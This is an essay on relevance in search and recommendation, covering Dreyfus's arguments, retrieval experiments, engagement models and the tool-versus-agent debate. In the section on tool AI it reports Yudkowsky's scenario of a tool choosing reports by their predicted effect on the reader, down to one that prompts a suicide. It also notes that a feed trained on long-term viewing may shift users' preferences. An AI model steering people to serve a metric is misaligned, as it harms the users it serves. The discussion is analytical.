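Google's success therefore doesn't test Stoner's clusters, but it does support his more general point that a program can use human judgements it doesn't understand. He was too optimistic about spam. He thought no legitimate site would intentionally link to a spam page, so spam would form an isolated cluster that an engine could ignore. But spammers can buy links from legitimate sites, and a link is good evidence of relevance only if its author made it for the reason the program's designers assumed.

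Stoner also argued that libraries hide relevant books. A catalogue that files novels under literature is no help to someone looking for novels whose characters have breast cancer. Librarians can list a book under several headings, but if they listed it under everything it touches on, each heading would contain too many books to be useful. Librarians have bodies and concerns, and they understand what they classify, but they still can't anticipate every reason for wanting a book.

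### Dreyfus changes his mind

In the preface to the second edition, Dreyfus says that he has "cut out all the gloomy predictions" about search and explained how Google works instead. He writes that the people whose judgement he trusted in 1999 were deeply pessimistic. Others in the field were also pessimistic. In *Users lost*, a speech accepting a major research award, Saracevic (1997) called the performance of web search engines "incredibly poor" for users.

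The growth of the web had been a main reason for this pessimism. More pages mean more useless matches for an engine that only matches words, but an engine that counts links also gets more judgements to work with. Dreyfus now accepted that growth could make search better.

Dreyfus explains the breakthrough incorrectly when he writes that Google could learn from the fact that people looking for information had "clicked on certain sites and not others". PageRank uses links, as the passages he quotes from Google's founders show. An author makes a link for readers in general, while a click comes from someone who is looking for something at that moment. Dreyfus's description is closer to what Google later did with its records of clicks. It also suits his theory better, because the person who clicks is the one with the concern.

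Dreyfus gave up the forecast but kept the theory, and in the second edition he still warns that people who lived online through virtual bodies would largely lose their sense of relevance. In a note, he also doubts Powerset, a company that promised a search engine for questions in everyday language. He thought it had ignored the problems that Lenat failed to solve. Language models have since made such questions routine, by a method that neither Lenat nor Dreyfus had in mind.

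### Which premise fell?

Google finds relevant pages without a body or concerns, so Dreyfus's first premise is false if it is about what a searcher or a program must have to find a relevant page. But what makes a page relevant can still depend on the user's concerns. The guideline on ACE inhibitors is relevant to Nora because she wants to protect her health, whatever kind of program finds it for her.

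The other reading is that concerns were always needed and people supplied them. Authors wrote pages and made links because they cared about something, and searchers put their needs into words and chose from the results. The philosopher Neil Levy had already made part of this point in a 2002 review of the first edition of *On the Internet*. He wrote that it is "simply up to the user to supply the missing common sense", for example by guessing which words a helpful page would contain.

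On this reading, all three stated premises could be true of the Google that Dreyfus described in 2009. The false premise is an unstated one, that the form of the web is no guide to what people find relevant. His own explanation of Google supports this reading, since he says it captures what is important to people without understanding what it finds.

The second reading is the better account of that version of Google, but it risks becoming impossible to refute. If every text a program learns from counts as a supply of human concerns, no program's success could count against this reading. A map of the safe paths across a bog may exist only because people didn't want to drown. But the map works although nothing is at stake for it, and it keeps working after the surveyor is dead, except where the bog has shifted.

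To be a definite claim, the second reading should predict that search engines do well where people have left evidence of similar needs and badly where they haven't. The results in the previous section only partly fit this prediction. Some systems can find the right document for a question even when no user has linked the two, so the evidence doesn't have to be a judgement about that particular case. But a system can't learn which tablets Nora takes from records of other people's searches.

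Both readings support premise 2 of the argument from search engines, that a system can track relevance without needs of its own. But they have different consequences for premise 4, which extends this claim to open-ended problems. If people have to supply the concerns, a tool may do badly on problems that nobody has yet cared enough to describe.

### What searchers don't see

The discussion so far assumes that Google finds what is relevant. In the first edition, Dreyfus explained why it might only seem to. *Knowledge abundance* (Weinberger, 2002) reports that the explanation came from Swanson, through an email from the information scientist David Blair. With so many pages to choose from, an engine is bound to find some relevant ones, and the user never sees the better pages that it missed. *On The Internet* (Carden, 2004), a reader's summary of the book, also describes this as an explanation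 of how Google looks good.

Swanson named this the "fallacy of abundance" in 1960. He was thinking of scientists who believed they could always find in the library whatever they had missed when it first came out. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) quotes his warning that finding so much "creates an illusion that little remains hidden". Dreyfus left the fallacy out of his 2009 chapter on search without explaining what was wrong with it.

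The best-known evidence for this comes from lawyers. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested STAIRS, an IBM program that found documents by the words in them. The collection held almost 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for the defence in a $237 million lawsuit over the building of San Francisco's rapid transit system. The case had just been settled, but the test imitated how the lawyers would have searched during it.

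Two defence lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into queries. The lawyers graded each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed it had found more than 75 percent of the relevant documents.

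To measure recall, Blair and Maron had to estimate how many relevant documents the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2 percent of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have contained very few relevant documents. They instead sampled from groups of documents that narrowly failed to match the query. If a query required the words A, B, C and D, one group contained A, B and C but not D, and another contained A and B but not C or D. Four words give 2⁴ − 2 = 14 such groups, excluding documents with all four words or none. The lawyers then judged the samples without knowing that they weren't results of their own searches.

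For the 40 requests used in the calculation, average precision was 79 percent and average recall was 20 percent. The lowest recall was 2.8 percent. The recall figures are upper estimates, because there may have been other relevant documents outside the sampled groups. According to Blair, IBM had claimed that STAIRS could reach 80 to 90 percent.

The lawyers were astonished, but their mistake is easy to understand. About four out of five documents they received were relevant, and nobody could remember 350,000 pages well enough to notice what was missing. Many of the missing documents used unexpected words. One request concerned an accident, which people who may have been to blame called an "unfortunate situation". The minutes of one meeting began with someone saying that they all knew why they were there. A device called "trap correction" in one document was called the "wire warp", the "Roman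 circle method" or the "air truck" in others. The evaluators spent more than 40 hours tracing these names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

Adding words to a query made the problem worse. The lawyers' side often had to do this, because a single word could return over 10,000 documents. But each extra word helps only if the searcher thinks of it and the relevant document contains it. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7 for one word, and 0.5 and 0.6 for another. If all of these are independent, the chance that a query requiring both words will find a given relevant document is

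0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126

If all ten probabilities for a five-word query are 0.7, their product is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, so the query would find fewer than 3 percent of the relevant documents.

The study shows that satisfied users are poor evidence of high recall, so Google's popularity alone could not have justified Dreyfus's change of mind. But the study doesn't support his theory either. The lawyers had bodies and concerns, and they had worked on the case from the beginning. When they typed their own queries for five of the requests, their recall was 15 percent and the paralegals' was 11 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The lawyers' knowledge of the case did help them recognize relevant documents, which they did very consistently, but they couldn't predict how other people had worded things. A program that has learned from large amounts of text may be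 better at that.

Salton (1986), a pioneer of automatic search, replied to the study. Blair quotes him as saying that its recall figures were typical of existing systems and even represented a high order of effectiveness. If so, people who searched in other ways were also missing a lot. MEDLARS searches had missed many relevant articles too, even though people who could understand the articles had indexed them.

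Progress was slow at first. In 1996 Blair wrote that most commercial systems still searched in basically the same way as STAIRS. Of 85 products in an industry survey, only five could find documents by related terms as well as by the words in the query. He called the performance of the more advanced systems at TREC modest.

Later tests are better evidence that search really works. Test collections show at least some of the relevant documents each system missed, even if a searcher would have been satisfied with the results. In these tests, newer systems have often found more of the known relevant documents than word matching did. A language model could connect "unfortunate situation" with an accident, though it might need the date and the list of people present to make sense of the minutes.

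Nobody knows what share of the relevant pages a web search finds, since nobody can judge every page on the web. This doesn't matter for many searches. Weinberger replied to Dreyfus that when knowledge is abundant, people just need "what's good enough", which is true of someone looking for a pancake recipe but not of a lawyer who needs every vital document. Blair mentions a utility company that had to shut down four nuclear reactors, at a cost of $2 million a day, because its system couldn't retrieve safety manuals quickly and reliably. People must also be able to tell what is good enough. If Nora finds the post claiming that any painkiller is fine, she may stop looking.

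There is more direct evidence from lawsuits. In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared computer-assisted searches with manual review by law students and professional reviewers, using five requests from a TREC exercise on legal documents. Average recall was about 77 percent for the computer-assisted searches and 59 percent for the manual review. The first figure is close to the recall that the lawyers in 1985 wrongly believed they were getting. For four of the five requests, the program had learned from documents that a person had marked as relevant or irrelevant.

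## In what sense a search engine has no goals

A program that sorts documents for a lawsuit doesn't care who wins. But someone trained it to agree with a lawyer's decisions, and the firm that pays for it cares a great deal. Premise 3 of the argument from search engines is that they select relevant material and have no goals. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a goal, and people use the word for at least four things:

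- the measure that engineers train a system to improve, such as how often its rankings agree with human raters
- an assigned goal, which the system pursues by varying its means
- the purposes of the people who design or own the system
- a concern of the system's own

A training measure differs from an assigned goal, though the two are easy to confuse. During training, the rankings of a program like RankNet match the raters' judgments more and more closely, but once engineers fix its weights and put it to use, it only calculates scores. If every rater then changed their mind, its rankings would stay the same. A thermostat has an assigned goal even though nobody trained it, and it keeps the boiler on for longer if someone opens a window.

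### Google Maps as a tool

The best-known case for software without goals comes from Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he criticized the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on making advanced AI safe, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example, in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), is Google Maps. It scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. The program has no utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number to be made as high as possible, so it has no reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky thought Google Search worked in essentially the same way.

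He contrasts two sets of instructions, one for a tool and one for an agent. Both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action. He concludes that even a very powerful AI could be a tool, as long as its programmers can separate the calculation from what comes after it.

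One objection is that a utility function can be fitted to anything. If we assign the value 1 to the exact sequence of actions a system took and 0 to every other sequence, the system has maximized its utility. The same is true of a stone that lay in a field all day. Karnofsky accepts this and answers that no such parameter drives the program's operations. That seems right about the stone, because we can write its function only after seeing what it did. But he doesn't explain what it takes for a parameter to drive a program.

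Karnofsky's own sketch of a tool contains a utility function, which makes it harder to say that a tool has no goals. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, quotes a few lines of code that Karnofsky wrote to illustrate the idea. The code builds a utility function from the user's request, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest utility. The utility function is a smaller problem than it seems, because it comes from the user and the program does nothing to carry out the action it reports.

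Yudkowsky's objection to the final step, the report, is stronger. Suppose a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, and nobody can follow its reasons. Its designers will want reports that people understand, so the program will have to choose reports by their predicted effect on the reader. That requires a measure of a good effect, and the wrong measure could be dangerous. In an example that Yudkowsky takes from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

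This objection applies more to search than to maps. Google Maps scores a route by how long the drive would take, and displaying the route doesn't make the drive shorter. A search engine that ranks by predicted clicks scores each result by how people will react to seeing it. In a feed that automatically plays the top-scoring video, displaying the video is the action, so Karnofsky's distinction between reporting and acting no longer applies.

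### When it helps to say that a system wants something

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that can replace the vague word "drives". To take the intentional stance towards a system is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Most people can't follow a chess computer's calculations, so they can predict its moves only in this way, for example by assuming that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett admitted that we could also say a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. But we learn nothing new about the lectern by saying this, just as we learn nothing new about the stone by giving it a utility function.

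A route planner passes part of this test. We can predict most of its routes by assuming that it wants the driver to arrive early. But that assumption would also lead us to expect it to make up a road closure when a driver keeps choosing the slow road, and it never does.

Assuming that a search engine with fixed weights has a goal is a poor way to predict what it will do. Suppose it wants Nora to find the guideline on ACE inhibitors. When she ignores all ten results and types the same four words again, a librarian would try something else, but the engine returns the same ten results. Assuming that it wants clicks works better, because this predicts that misleading headlines will rank too high. But this assumption works only because of how engineers trained the engine, and it fails when getting a click would take anything other than putting pages in order.

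*What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a comment on Karnofsky's original post, asks how a tool ordered to reach a goal differs, as a machine, from an agent programmed with the same goal. If the only difference is who set the goal, the machines themselves do not differ. Dennett's test suggests looking instead at what the machine does when its first attempt fails.

The comment also mentions that evolution set the goals of human beings. Evolution may explain why Nora's knee hurts, but she is the one the pain is bad for. People's concerns are therefore not just another kind of assigned goal, because their origin isn't what makes them concerns.

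Dennett saw no sharp line between thermostats and people, and he may have been right about beliefs and goals. Concerns are different, because treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals can make it easy to predict even if it has no concerns. A chess computer reliably defends its king, but losing is no worse for it than winning.

### Four hard cases

None of the following systems has a concern. They differ in the other three respects.

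| System | Training measure | Assigned goal | Other people's purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | none | the temperature on the dial | the residents want to be comfortable |
| Route planner | accuracy of predicted travel times | none | the driver wants to arrive, and the company wants users |
| Ranking system that tries out results | clicks | clicks over many searches | searchers want answers, and the company wants revenue |
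| Feed tuned to hold attention | viewing time | total viewing time, if it plans beyond the next video | viewers want various things, and the company wants revenue |

The thermostat is the simplest of the four, but it has the clearest assigned goal. Yudkowsky gives other examples of software that acts without asking, such as a car's stability control. Assigned goals are therefore common and often harmless, especially when the system has few means of pursuing them, as with a thermostat that can only turn a boiler on or off.

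A ranking system that only records clicks never learns about pages it doesn't show, so some systems deliberately try pages out. One well-known rule, which Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, is to show the page with the highest value of

click rate + √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the system has shown this page, and *N* is the number of times it has shown all the candidates together. Suppose page A has had 300 clicks in 1,000 showings, and page B has had 2 clicks in 10. A scores 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42 and B scores 0.20 + 1.18 = 1.38. A has the better record, but the system shows B because ten showings are little evidence. If B's click rate is still 20 percent after 300 showings, A scores higher.

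Under this rule, the system gives up likely clicks now to get more later, and it adjusts its choices to the results. That is enough for an assigned goal, although the system can only choose which page to show. To the objection that a tool might need to act in order to collect data, Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data as given, perhaps with a fixed set of simple, safe actions for getting more, and otherwise recommends what to collect. Trying out two pages counts as such an action. But the company decides that the trial is safe, and the searcher who gets page B usually doesn't know she is part of one. Such trials also help a system learn, which is part of the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that agents will outperform tools.

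A feed that ranks each video by how long a person will probably watch it resembles a search engine with fixed weights. It comes closer to an agent if engineers train it to maximize viewing over a longer period, because it may then choose a video for its effect on what the person watches later. In 2019, Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described a YouTube recommender they had trained to take future rewards into account. Changing what people like is one way to increase long-term viewing, and training could favour this without anyone intending it.

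### When the owner wants something else

Suppose a shop pays to appear above the results when Nora searches for ibuprofen. The ranking program may have correctly put the guideline first, but she sees the shop's page before it, and the search company earns money if she clicks. The program has no interest in the sale, but the company that owns it does and decides what appears on the page.

In 1998, before Google sold any advertising, its founders, Brin and Page, predicted that search engines funded by advertisers would be biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of consumers. The interests of advertisers and consumers often coincide, since people who find what they want are likely to come back. But a search company is under little pressure to serve people well if they would come back anyway.

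According to *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, Judge Mehta's August 2024 ruling cites an internal study in which Google found that it could make its search results worse without losing revenue. Google also admitted that it changes its product without worrying that users might go elsewhere. The court treated this as a sign of monopoly power.

The study is about what Google could do and is not evidence that it deliberately made search worse. A company may have other reasons to maintain quality, such as professional pride or fear of future competitors. But the finding does mean Google's revenue is a poor measure of how well it meets people's information needs. Some users may also be unable to tell when results get worse, like the lawyers who thought their searches had found most of the relevant documents.

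### Why behaviour is poor evidence of what people want

Even a well-meaning owner would have to find out what users want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that users' behavior can give the wrong answer. They imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, a refill would probably be welcome.

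Kleinberg and his co-authors model a person as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, and take the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants. The person looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth *v* on average, and the time spent on it would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability *q*. Each item also has a probability *p* of making the impulsive self go on to the next one, even if the reflective self has had enough. They call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

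The expected number of items that the reflective self wants is 1 + *q* + *q*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *q*). Each of these brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*. After that, the chance of seeing at least one more item is *p*, the chance of at least two more is *p*², and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted items. Each of those costs *W*. For someone who uses the platform at all, this gives

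session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and stays away, so both figures are zero. For example, with *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, the person wants ten items on average:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Expected unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
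| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9, if the person came | 0 | 0 |

A platform that can observe only session length will keep making its content more moreish until *p* reaches 5/6, where sessions are longest and the person gains nothing. Beyond that point, the person suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, sessions are longest where the net benefit falls to zero, because a higher *p* lengthens sessions as long as the benefit is positive.

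The platform could also have reached 15 items by making its content better. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises from 0.9 to 14/15, sessions again last 15 items on average, but the net benefit is 7.5. Session length alone doesn't distinguish the person who gains 7.5 from the one who gains nothing.

More moreish content can also be more enjoyable. Suppose that *v* rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*, and *q* is again 0.9. The net benefit then increases from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5. Sessions keep getting longer until *p* is about 0.9, by which point the benefit has fallen to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to net benefit only until *p* reaches 0.5, and the session data don't show where that turning point is.

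In this model the platform's owner wants only to make users happy. The mistake comes from treating what users do as evidence of what they prefer, so replacing the owner with a charity would not correct it. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a browser add-on that re-ranks a feed for the user's benefit will also promote whatever keeps the user engaged, if its only data is the user's activity.

The model doesn't estimate how common the problem is, and it's debatable whether the reflective self's preferences should always take priority. Someone who planned to read about pensions but watched otters instead may not have made a mistake. The model also fits feeds better than search, where few people would take a long session as a sign of success, since it may just mean that the results were bad. But clicks have a similar weakness, as Lehman's warning about clickbait implies.

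### What happens when someone asks

Researchers can check behaviour against what people say they want. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 806 Twitter users in February 2023 rated the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking system had chosen for them and the ten latest from accounts they followed. Overall, they wanted the chosen tweets only slightly more than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They wanted the chosen political tweets less than the political tweets among the latest, by 0.18 standard deviations. Of the political tweets that the system chose, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of those among the latest tweets.

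In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults put together the feeds they said they wanted. These feeds had less in common with the feed that would maximize engagement than randomly ordered feeds did.

What people say is also imperfect evidence, because they may give the answer that sounds responsible or misjudge what they would enjoy. But answers and clicks are likely to be wrong in different ways, so a system that uses both should do better than one that uses only clicks.

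A large field test supports this. Facebook asked randomly chosen users how well the video they had just watched matched their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company's earlier rules for identifying people's interests had a precision of 48.3 percent when checked against the answers. Engineers then trained a small model to predict the answers of people who had not been asked, which raised precision to 63.2 percent. They gave its predictions some weight in the ranking. In a test on more than ten million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.8 percent, and engagement rose by 5.2 percent.

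This is the company's own account, but it suggests that engagement and satisfaction don't always conflict. Facebook seems to have found a change that made its videos better, not just harder to stop watching. We can't tell from this result what Meta would do if the two did conflict. The report counts each use of the new model as a success because it improved user retention, which is the company's purpose. A better test of Meta's priorities would be a change that made people happier but led them to leave sooner.

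Ranking can also affect people in ways they didn't ask for. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. This could happen without the ranking program having a political aim, or its engineers setting one, if the posts people react to differ politically from the posts they would otherwise have seen.

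### Which version of the third premise is true

Premise 3 is false if it means that search engines have no goals in any of the four senses, because engineers train them to improve some measure and companies run them for reasons of their own. It is closer to the truth if it means that they have no assigned goals. That is true of a ranking program with fixed weights, but not of one that runs its own trials. It is also not quite true of Google as a whole, whose engineers test one change after another and keep those that improve the figures they care about. They do what the trial rule does, but with many more means.

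A search engine has no goals only in the sense that it has no concerns. That is enough for premise 2, but advocates of tool AI might hope for more. Karnofsky wanted a tool because a program with nothing to gain has no reason to deceive its user, and a search engine has nothing to gain from Nora. But if its engineers trained it on clicks and its owner sells the top position, she may still see the shop's page first and never scroll down to the guideline.

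## When users cannot yet say what they need

Premise 4 of the argument from search engines is that what works for search extends to open-ended problems. Nora's problem was fairly well defined. Her query left out most of what mattered, but she knew what she wanted to find out, and a pharmacist could have learned it from her in a minute. Many people who use a search engine couldn't tell anyone what they are looking for. If relevance is a relation between a document and a need, it isn't obvious what a tool should track for someone whose need is still unformed.

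### What librarians ask

*Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1968), by the library director Robert Taylor, distinguishes four levels of a question. This is a different Taylor from the philosopher who wrote about the jockey.

- **The visceral need** is the actual need, which may be no more than a vague dissatisfaction that the person can't put into words.
- **The conscious need** is a description in the person's head, still ambiguous and rambling.
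- **The formalized need** is a clear statement of what the person is in doubt about.
- **The compromised need** is the question the person brings to the library, after recasting it to suit what they think the library can deliver.

A search engine receives only the compromised need. Taylor says a good librarian works back from it to the formalized need, or even the conscious one, and bases the search on that. He interviewed librarians at companies and other specialized organizations, who described requests that had turned into different ones. One person asked for a copy of the magazine *Aviation Week* but was working on a broad company proposal about commercial aviation. Another asked whether a certain place existed, which led to a search for information on rat repellents.

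Taylor found that the librarians tried to learn five things: the subject, why the person wanted the information, the person's background, how the request fitted the library's files, and what sort of answer would be acceptable. Most of them thought the person's reason was crucial. Taylor writes that people often can't define what they want, but "they can discuss why they need it". One librarian complained that asking for the question in writing "doesn't help one bit", because the librarian gets no feedback from a written question.

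This is testimony from experienced people, without counts or comparisons. The interviews also did not test the four levels, which Taylor had proposed in earlier work. But his point about reasons is useful here because someone can have a definite goal without a definite question. A tool that learned the goal might be able to work out some of the question.

A query alone won't show whether the user knows what they need. Ingwersen's *Cognitive Information Retrieval* describes a "label effect", in which even people who know exactly what information they need tend to start with a single concept or a few words. The query *remote work* could come from a lawyer checking one clause or from a student who hasn't chosen a topic.

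### A gap one can't describe

Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, called the student's condition an anomalous state of knowledge. A person in this state recognizes that what they know is inadequate for some problem, but can't specify what is missing, often because specifying it would require already knowing it.

Most search systems of the time worked by best match, ranking documents by their similarity to the request. Belkin and colleagues objected that this assumes that people can specify what they require and that a request resembles the document that would satisfy it. The second assumption is doubtful because a document sets out what its author knows, while a request comes from someone who doesn't know it. Nora's query, for example, shared more words with a shop's page than with the guideline she needed.

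They proposed asking people to talk about their problem instead of stating a request. A program would convert the transcript into a network of words, linking words that occurred close together, and do the same for document abstracts. The shape of a person's network would then determine how to search. They tried the first steps with 35 people and judged, without comparing search results, that best match would be appropriate for only two of them. Ingwersen calls the experiments' results unsatisfactory but credits the work with changing how researchers thought about the problem.

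Newer systems largely no longer depend on the second assumption. A language model trained on questions and the passages that answer them can match the two even when they don't look alike, but this training still requires that there be a question.

### Picking berries

A need can also change during the search. In *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface*, Bates (1989) describes people gathering useful information one piece at a time, as they would pick huckleberries scattered over the bushes. Each piece may give them a new idea of what they are looking for, so they change what they ask for as well as how they word it. Bates rejects the standard picture, in which a person has one query and the system returns one set of results.

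Searching a subject index is one of six common techniques Bates describes. People also follow footnotes back to earlier work, find later work that cites a source, read through years of one journal, look along the shelf near a useful book, and check what else an author has written. Someone following a footnote does not have to describe the subject. In a survey she cites, 69 percent of social scientists relied on footnotes to find articles, while more than 87 percent used abstracting journals, the standard subject guides, only occasionally, rarely or never.

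Carol Kuhlthau, a researcher at Rutgers University, studied how such searches develop and how people feel during them. Kuhlthau (1991), in *Inside the Search Process*, divides a search into six stages:

| Stage | What the person has to do | Common feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | recognize that they need information | uncertainty |
| Selection | choose a general topic | optimism |
| Exploration | read around the topic | confusion, frustration, doubt |
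| Formulation | find a focus | clarity |
| Collection | gather material on that focus | confidence |
| Presentation | finish and use what they found | relief, with satisfaction or disappointment |

She developed the model from 26 able high school seniors, who kept journals and search logs while they wrote two research papers. Four years later, 20 of them answered the same questionnaire again. She had also interviewed six of the original students in depth, and she interviewed four of them again after college. By then, those four expected to be uncertain at the start of a project and had learned to tolerate it. She then surveyed 147 seniors at six schools, and her team surveyed 385 users of school, university and public libraries at 21 sites. Participants in both surveys answered questions at the beginning, middle and end of a project.

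The library users' thoughts generally became clearer and their confidence rose, as the model predicts. But at the end, only half could give a focused statement of their topic, and only a quarter were looking for information on a particular focus. At every stage, most said their task was to gather information or finish the job. Few said they were exploring or trying to find a focus. Kuhlthau concludes that best match works well after formulation "but not before".

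Many people, then, may finish a project without forming a precise need. That isn't always a failure, since some tasks don't require a personal angle. Most of her participants were students with assigned papers, so the proportion could be very different among people trying to repair a boiler.

The feelings change just when the focus appears, which someone who agrees with de Sousa that emotions direct attention might see as support. The evidence linking growing confidence to success is thin. Among the high school seniors, growing confidence had a correlation of 0.23 with a focused paper and 0.33 with the grade, so differences in confidence accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in focus and 11 percent of the variation in grades. The confidence may also have resulted from finding a focus.

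### The same person, later

If needs change in this way, one person should judge the same documents differently at different times. Solomon (1999), in *Relevanssi*, watched a student choose references for a paper on archives. After judging 16 of them, the student said they had a better idea of what to look for, went through them again, and dropped some that had seemed relevant. A month later, the topic had changed from a comparison of traditional and modern cataloguing methods to a comparison of the records that two institutions had made on similar subjects.

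Vakkari and Hakala (2000), in *Changes in relevance criteria and problem stages in task performance*, followed 11 students writing thesis proposals and had them search at the beginning, middle and end of a term. The students' relevance criteria changed with their understanding of the task, more for full documents than for references, although the findings supported the hypotheses only "to a certain extent". *Examination of relevance criteria choices and the information search process*, a controlled test with 39 people, also found that criteria varied over the search. These findings seem to conflict with Saracevic's conclusion that people's choices change more than their criteria do, but someone can keep "on topic" as a criterion while changing their mind about what the topic is. The 11 students' idea of what was on topic varied with the phase of their work.

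Oddy, Liddy and colleagues (1992), in *Towards the use of situational information in information retrieval*, looked for a way to predict such judgments. They wrote out a typical sequence of steps in empirical research, which they called a research script, and interviewed four researchers about searches from more than a year before. A researcher's position in the script at the time of the search was consistently a "strong predictor" of which documents they had found relevant. One researcher was just starting to study volunteers, and valued documents that covered many issues or suggested a method. Another was well into a statistical study of how courts sentence women. She wanted studies that covered women, race and sentencing together, and said that two out of three wasn't good enough.

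The word "predictor" is too strong for a finding from four interviews, especially when people were explaining choices they had already made. The finding is still useful in practice. The second researcher didn't mention her statistical method or how far along she was when she requested the search, but she readily explained both when asked, so any system that can ask a question could have learned them.

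### From remote work to unpaid waiting

Leila, a hypothetical student, has six weeks to write a paper on the effects of remote work. In the first week, she types *remote work* into a search engine. She keeps a review of studies on productivity and rejects a 1980s report about women who sewed clothes at home, because it is old and she isn't interested in sewing.

In week two Leila reads that remote work raises productivity in some studies and lowers it in others, which leaves her less sure of her topic than before. According to *Information Search Process*, a later summary of Kuhlthau's model, information commonly increases uncertainty early in a search. In week three she notices that nearly everyone in these studies has a salary. A footnote mentions call-centre staff who work from home on zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no paid work. By week four her question is who bears the cost when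 people on these contracts sit at home waiting for calls.

In week five she remembers the sewing report, which has a chapter on women who waited, unpaid, for the next delivery of cloth. She makes this the main comparison in her paper and gives the productivity review one sentence in the introduction.

A system that learned from Leila's choices in week one would have pushed the report further down. Suppose the review contains the words *remote*, *work* and *productivity*, and the report contains *work*, *home* and *waiting*. With relevance feedback at the same settings as in Nora's case, the report starts with half the review's score (1 against 2). After Leila accepts the review and rejects the report, the report's score is about two-fifths of the review's (1.6 against 4.1).

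Saying that the sewing report was relevant all along, and that Leila failed to see it, treats her later choice of topic as if she had already made it in week one. At that point she only wanted to write a good paper about some effect of remote work, and hundreds of documents could have helped with one such paper or another. If she had become interested in commuting and carbon emissions instead, the sewing report would have stayed useless to her.

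Nora's guideline was different because it was relevant to her health before she had thought of any question. So people may be unable to say what they need for two reasons. They may lack the knowledge or the words to ask for something that their goals and circumstances already determine would help. Or their goals can leave several questions open, in which case they don't need any particular document until they settle on a question.

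Real projects usually involve both. For *Studying Human Judgments of Relevance*, Anderson observed two experienced academics for more than two years. One of them, called Catherine in the study, came across an informal eight-page document that helped her set limits for her project. She then went back to material she had already collected and found a document that gave her a framework. At a conference, she also learned that she had been searching with outdated terms. A tool could have given her the current terms at any time, but it could have reliably recommended the framework only once she had some idea of her project's limits.

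Vakkari's more recent *Information search patterns in complex tasks* says that the way searches evolve during a task is still not well known. The studies establish that needs change, but they are too small to show how often a need changes as much as Leila's did.

### When stating the problem is part of solving it

In 1973 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used an architect designing a house as his main example of what he called an ill-structured problem. The architect starts without a definite test of a good design, but works on one manageable part at a time, and each part brings further requirements to mind. The problem becomes well defined piece by piece. Simon saw no reason to think that machines would need fundamentally new methods to work this way, provided they could retrieve the right requirements from a large memory at the right moment.

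Dreyfus could reply that this provision is the relevance problem again. That reply was strong in 1973, but it is much weaker now that a language model, given a sketch of a house, can point out that the bathroom has no window or that a wheelchair won't fit through the door.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught at Berkeley, were less optimistic in a paper on public planning published the same year. They called planning problems "wicked" and argued that planners can't collect the information before looking for a solution, because the information they need depends on the solution they have in mind. Someone who blames poverty on a lack of jobs will want figures on employers, while someone who blames it on poor education will want figures on schools. People also judge the results as better or worse, not as correct or incorrect, and the work has no clear end.

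The town council with the ageing pipeline has a similar problem. An architect can at least ask the client which requirements matter most, but the council members want different things. A tool could work out exactly what each member needs to know and still have no shared need to serve.

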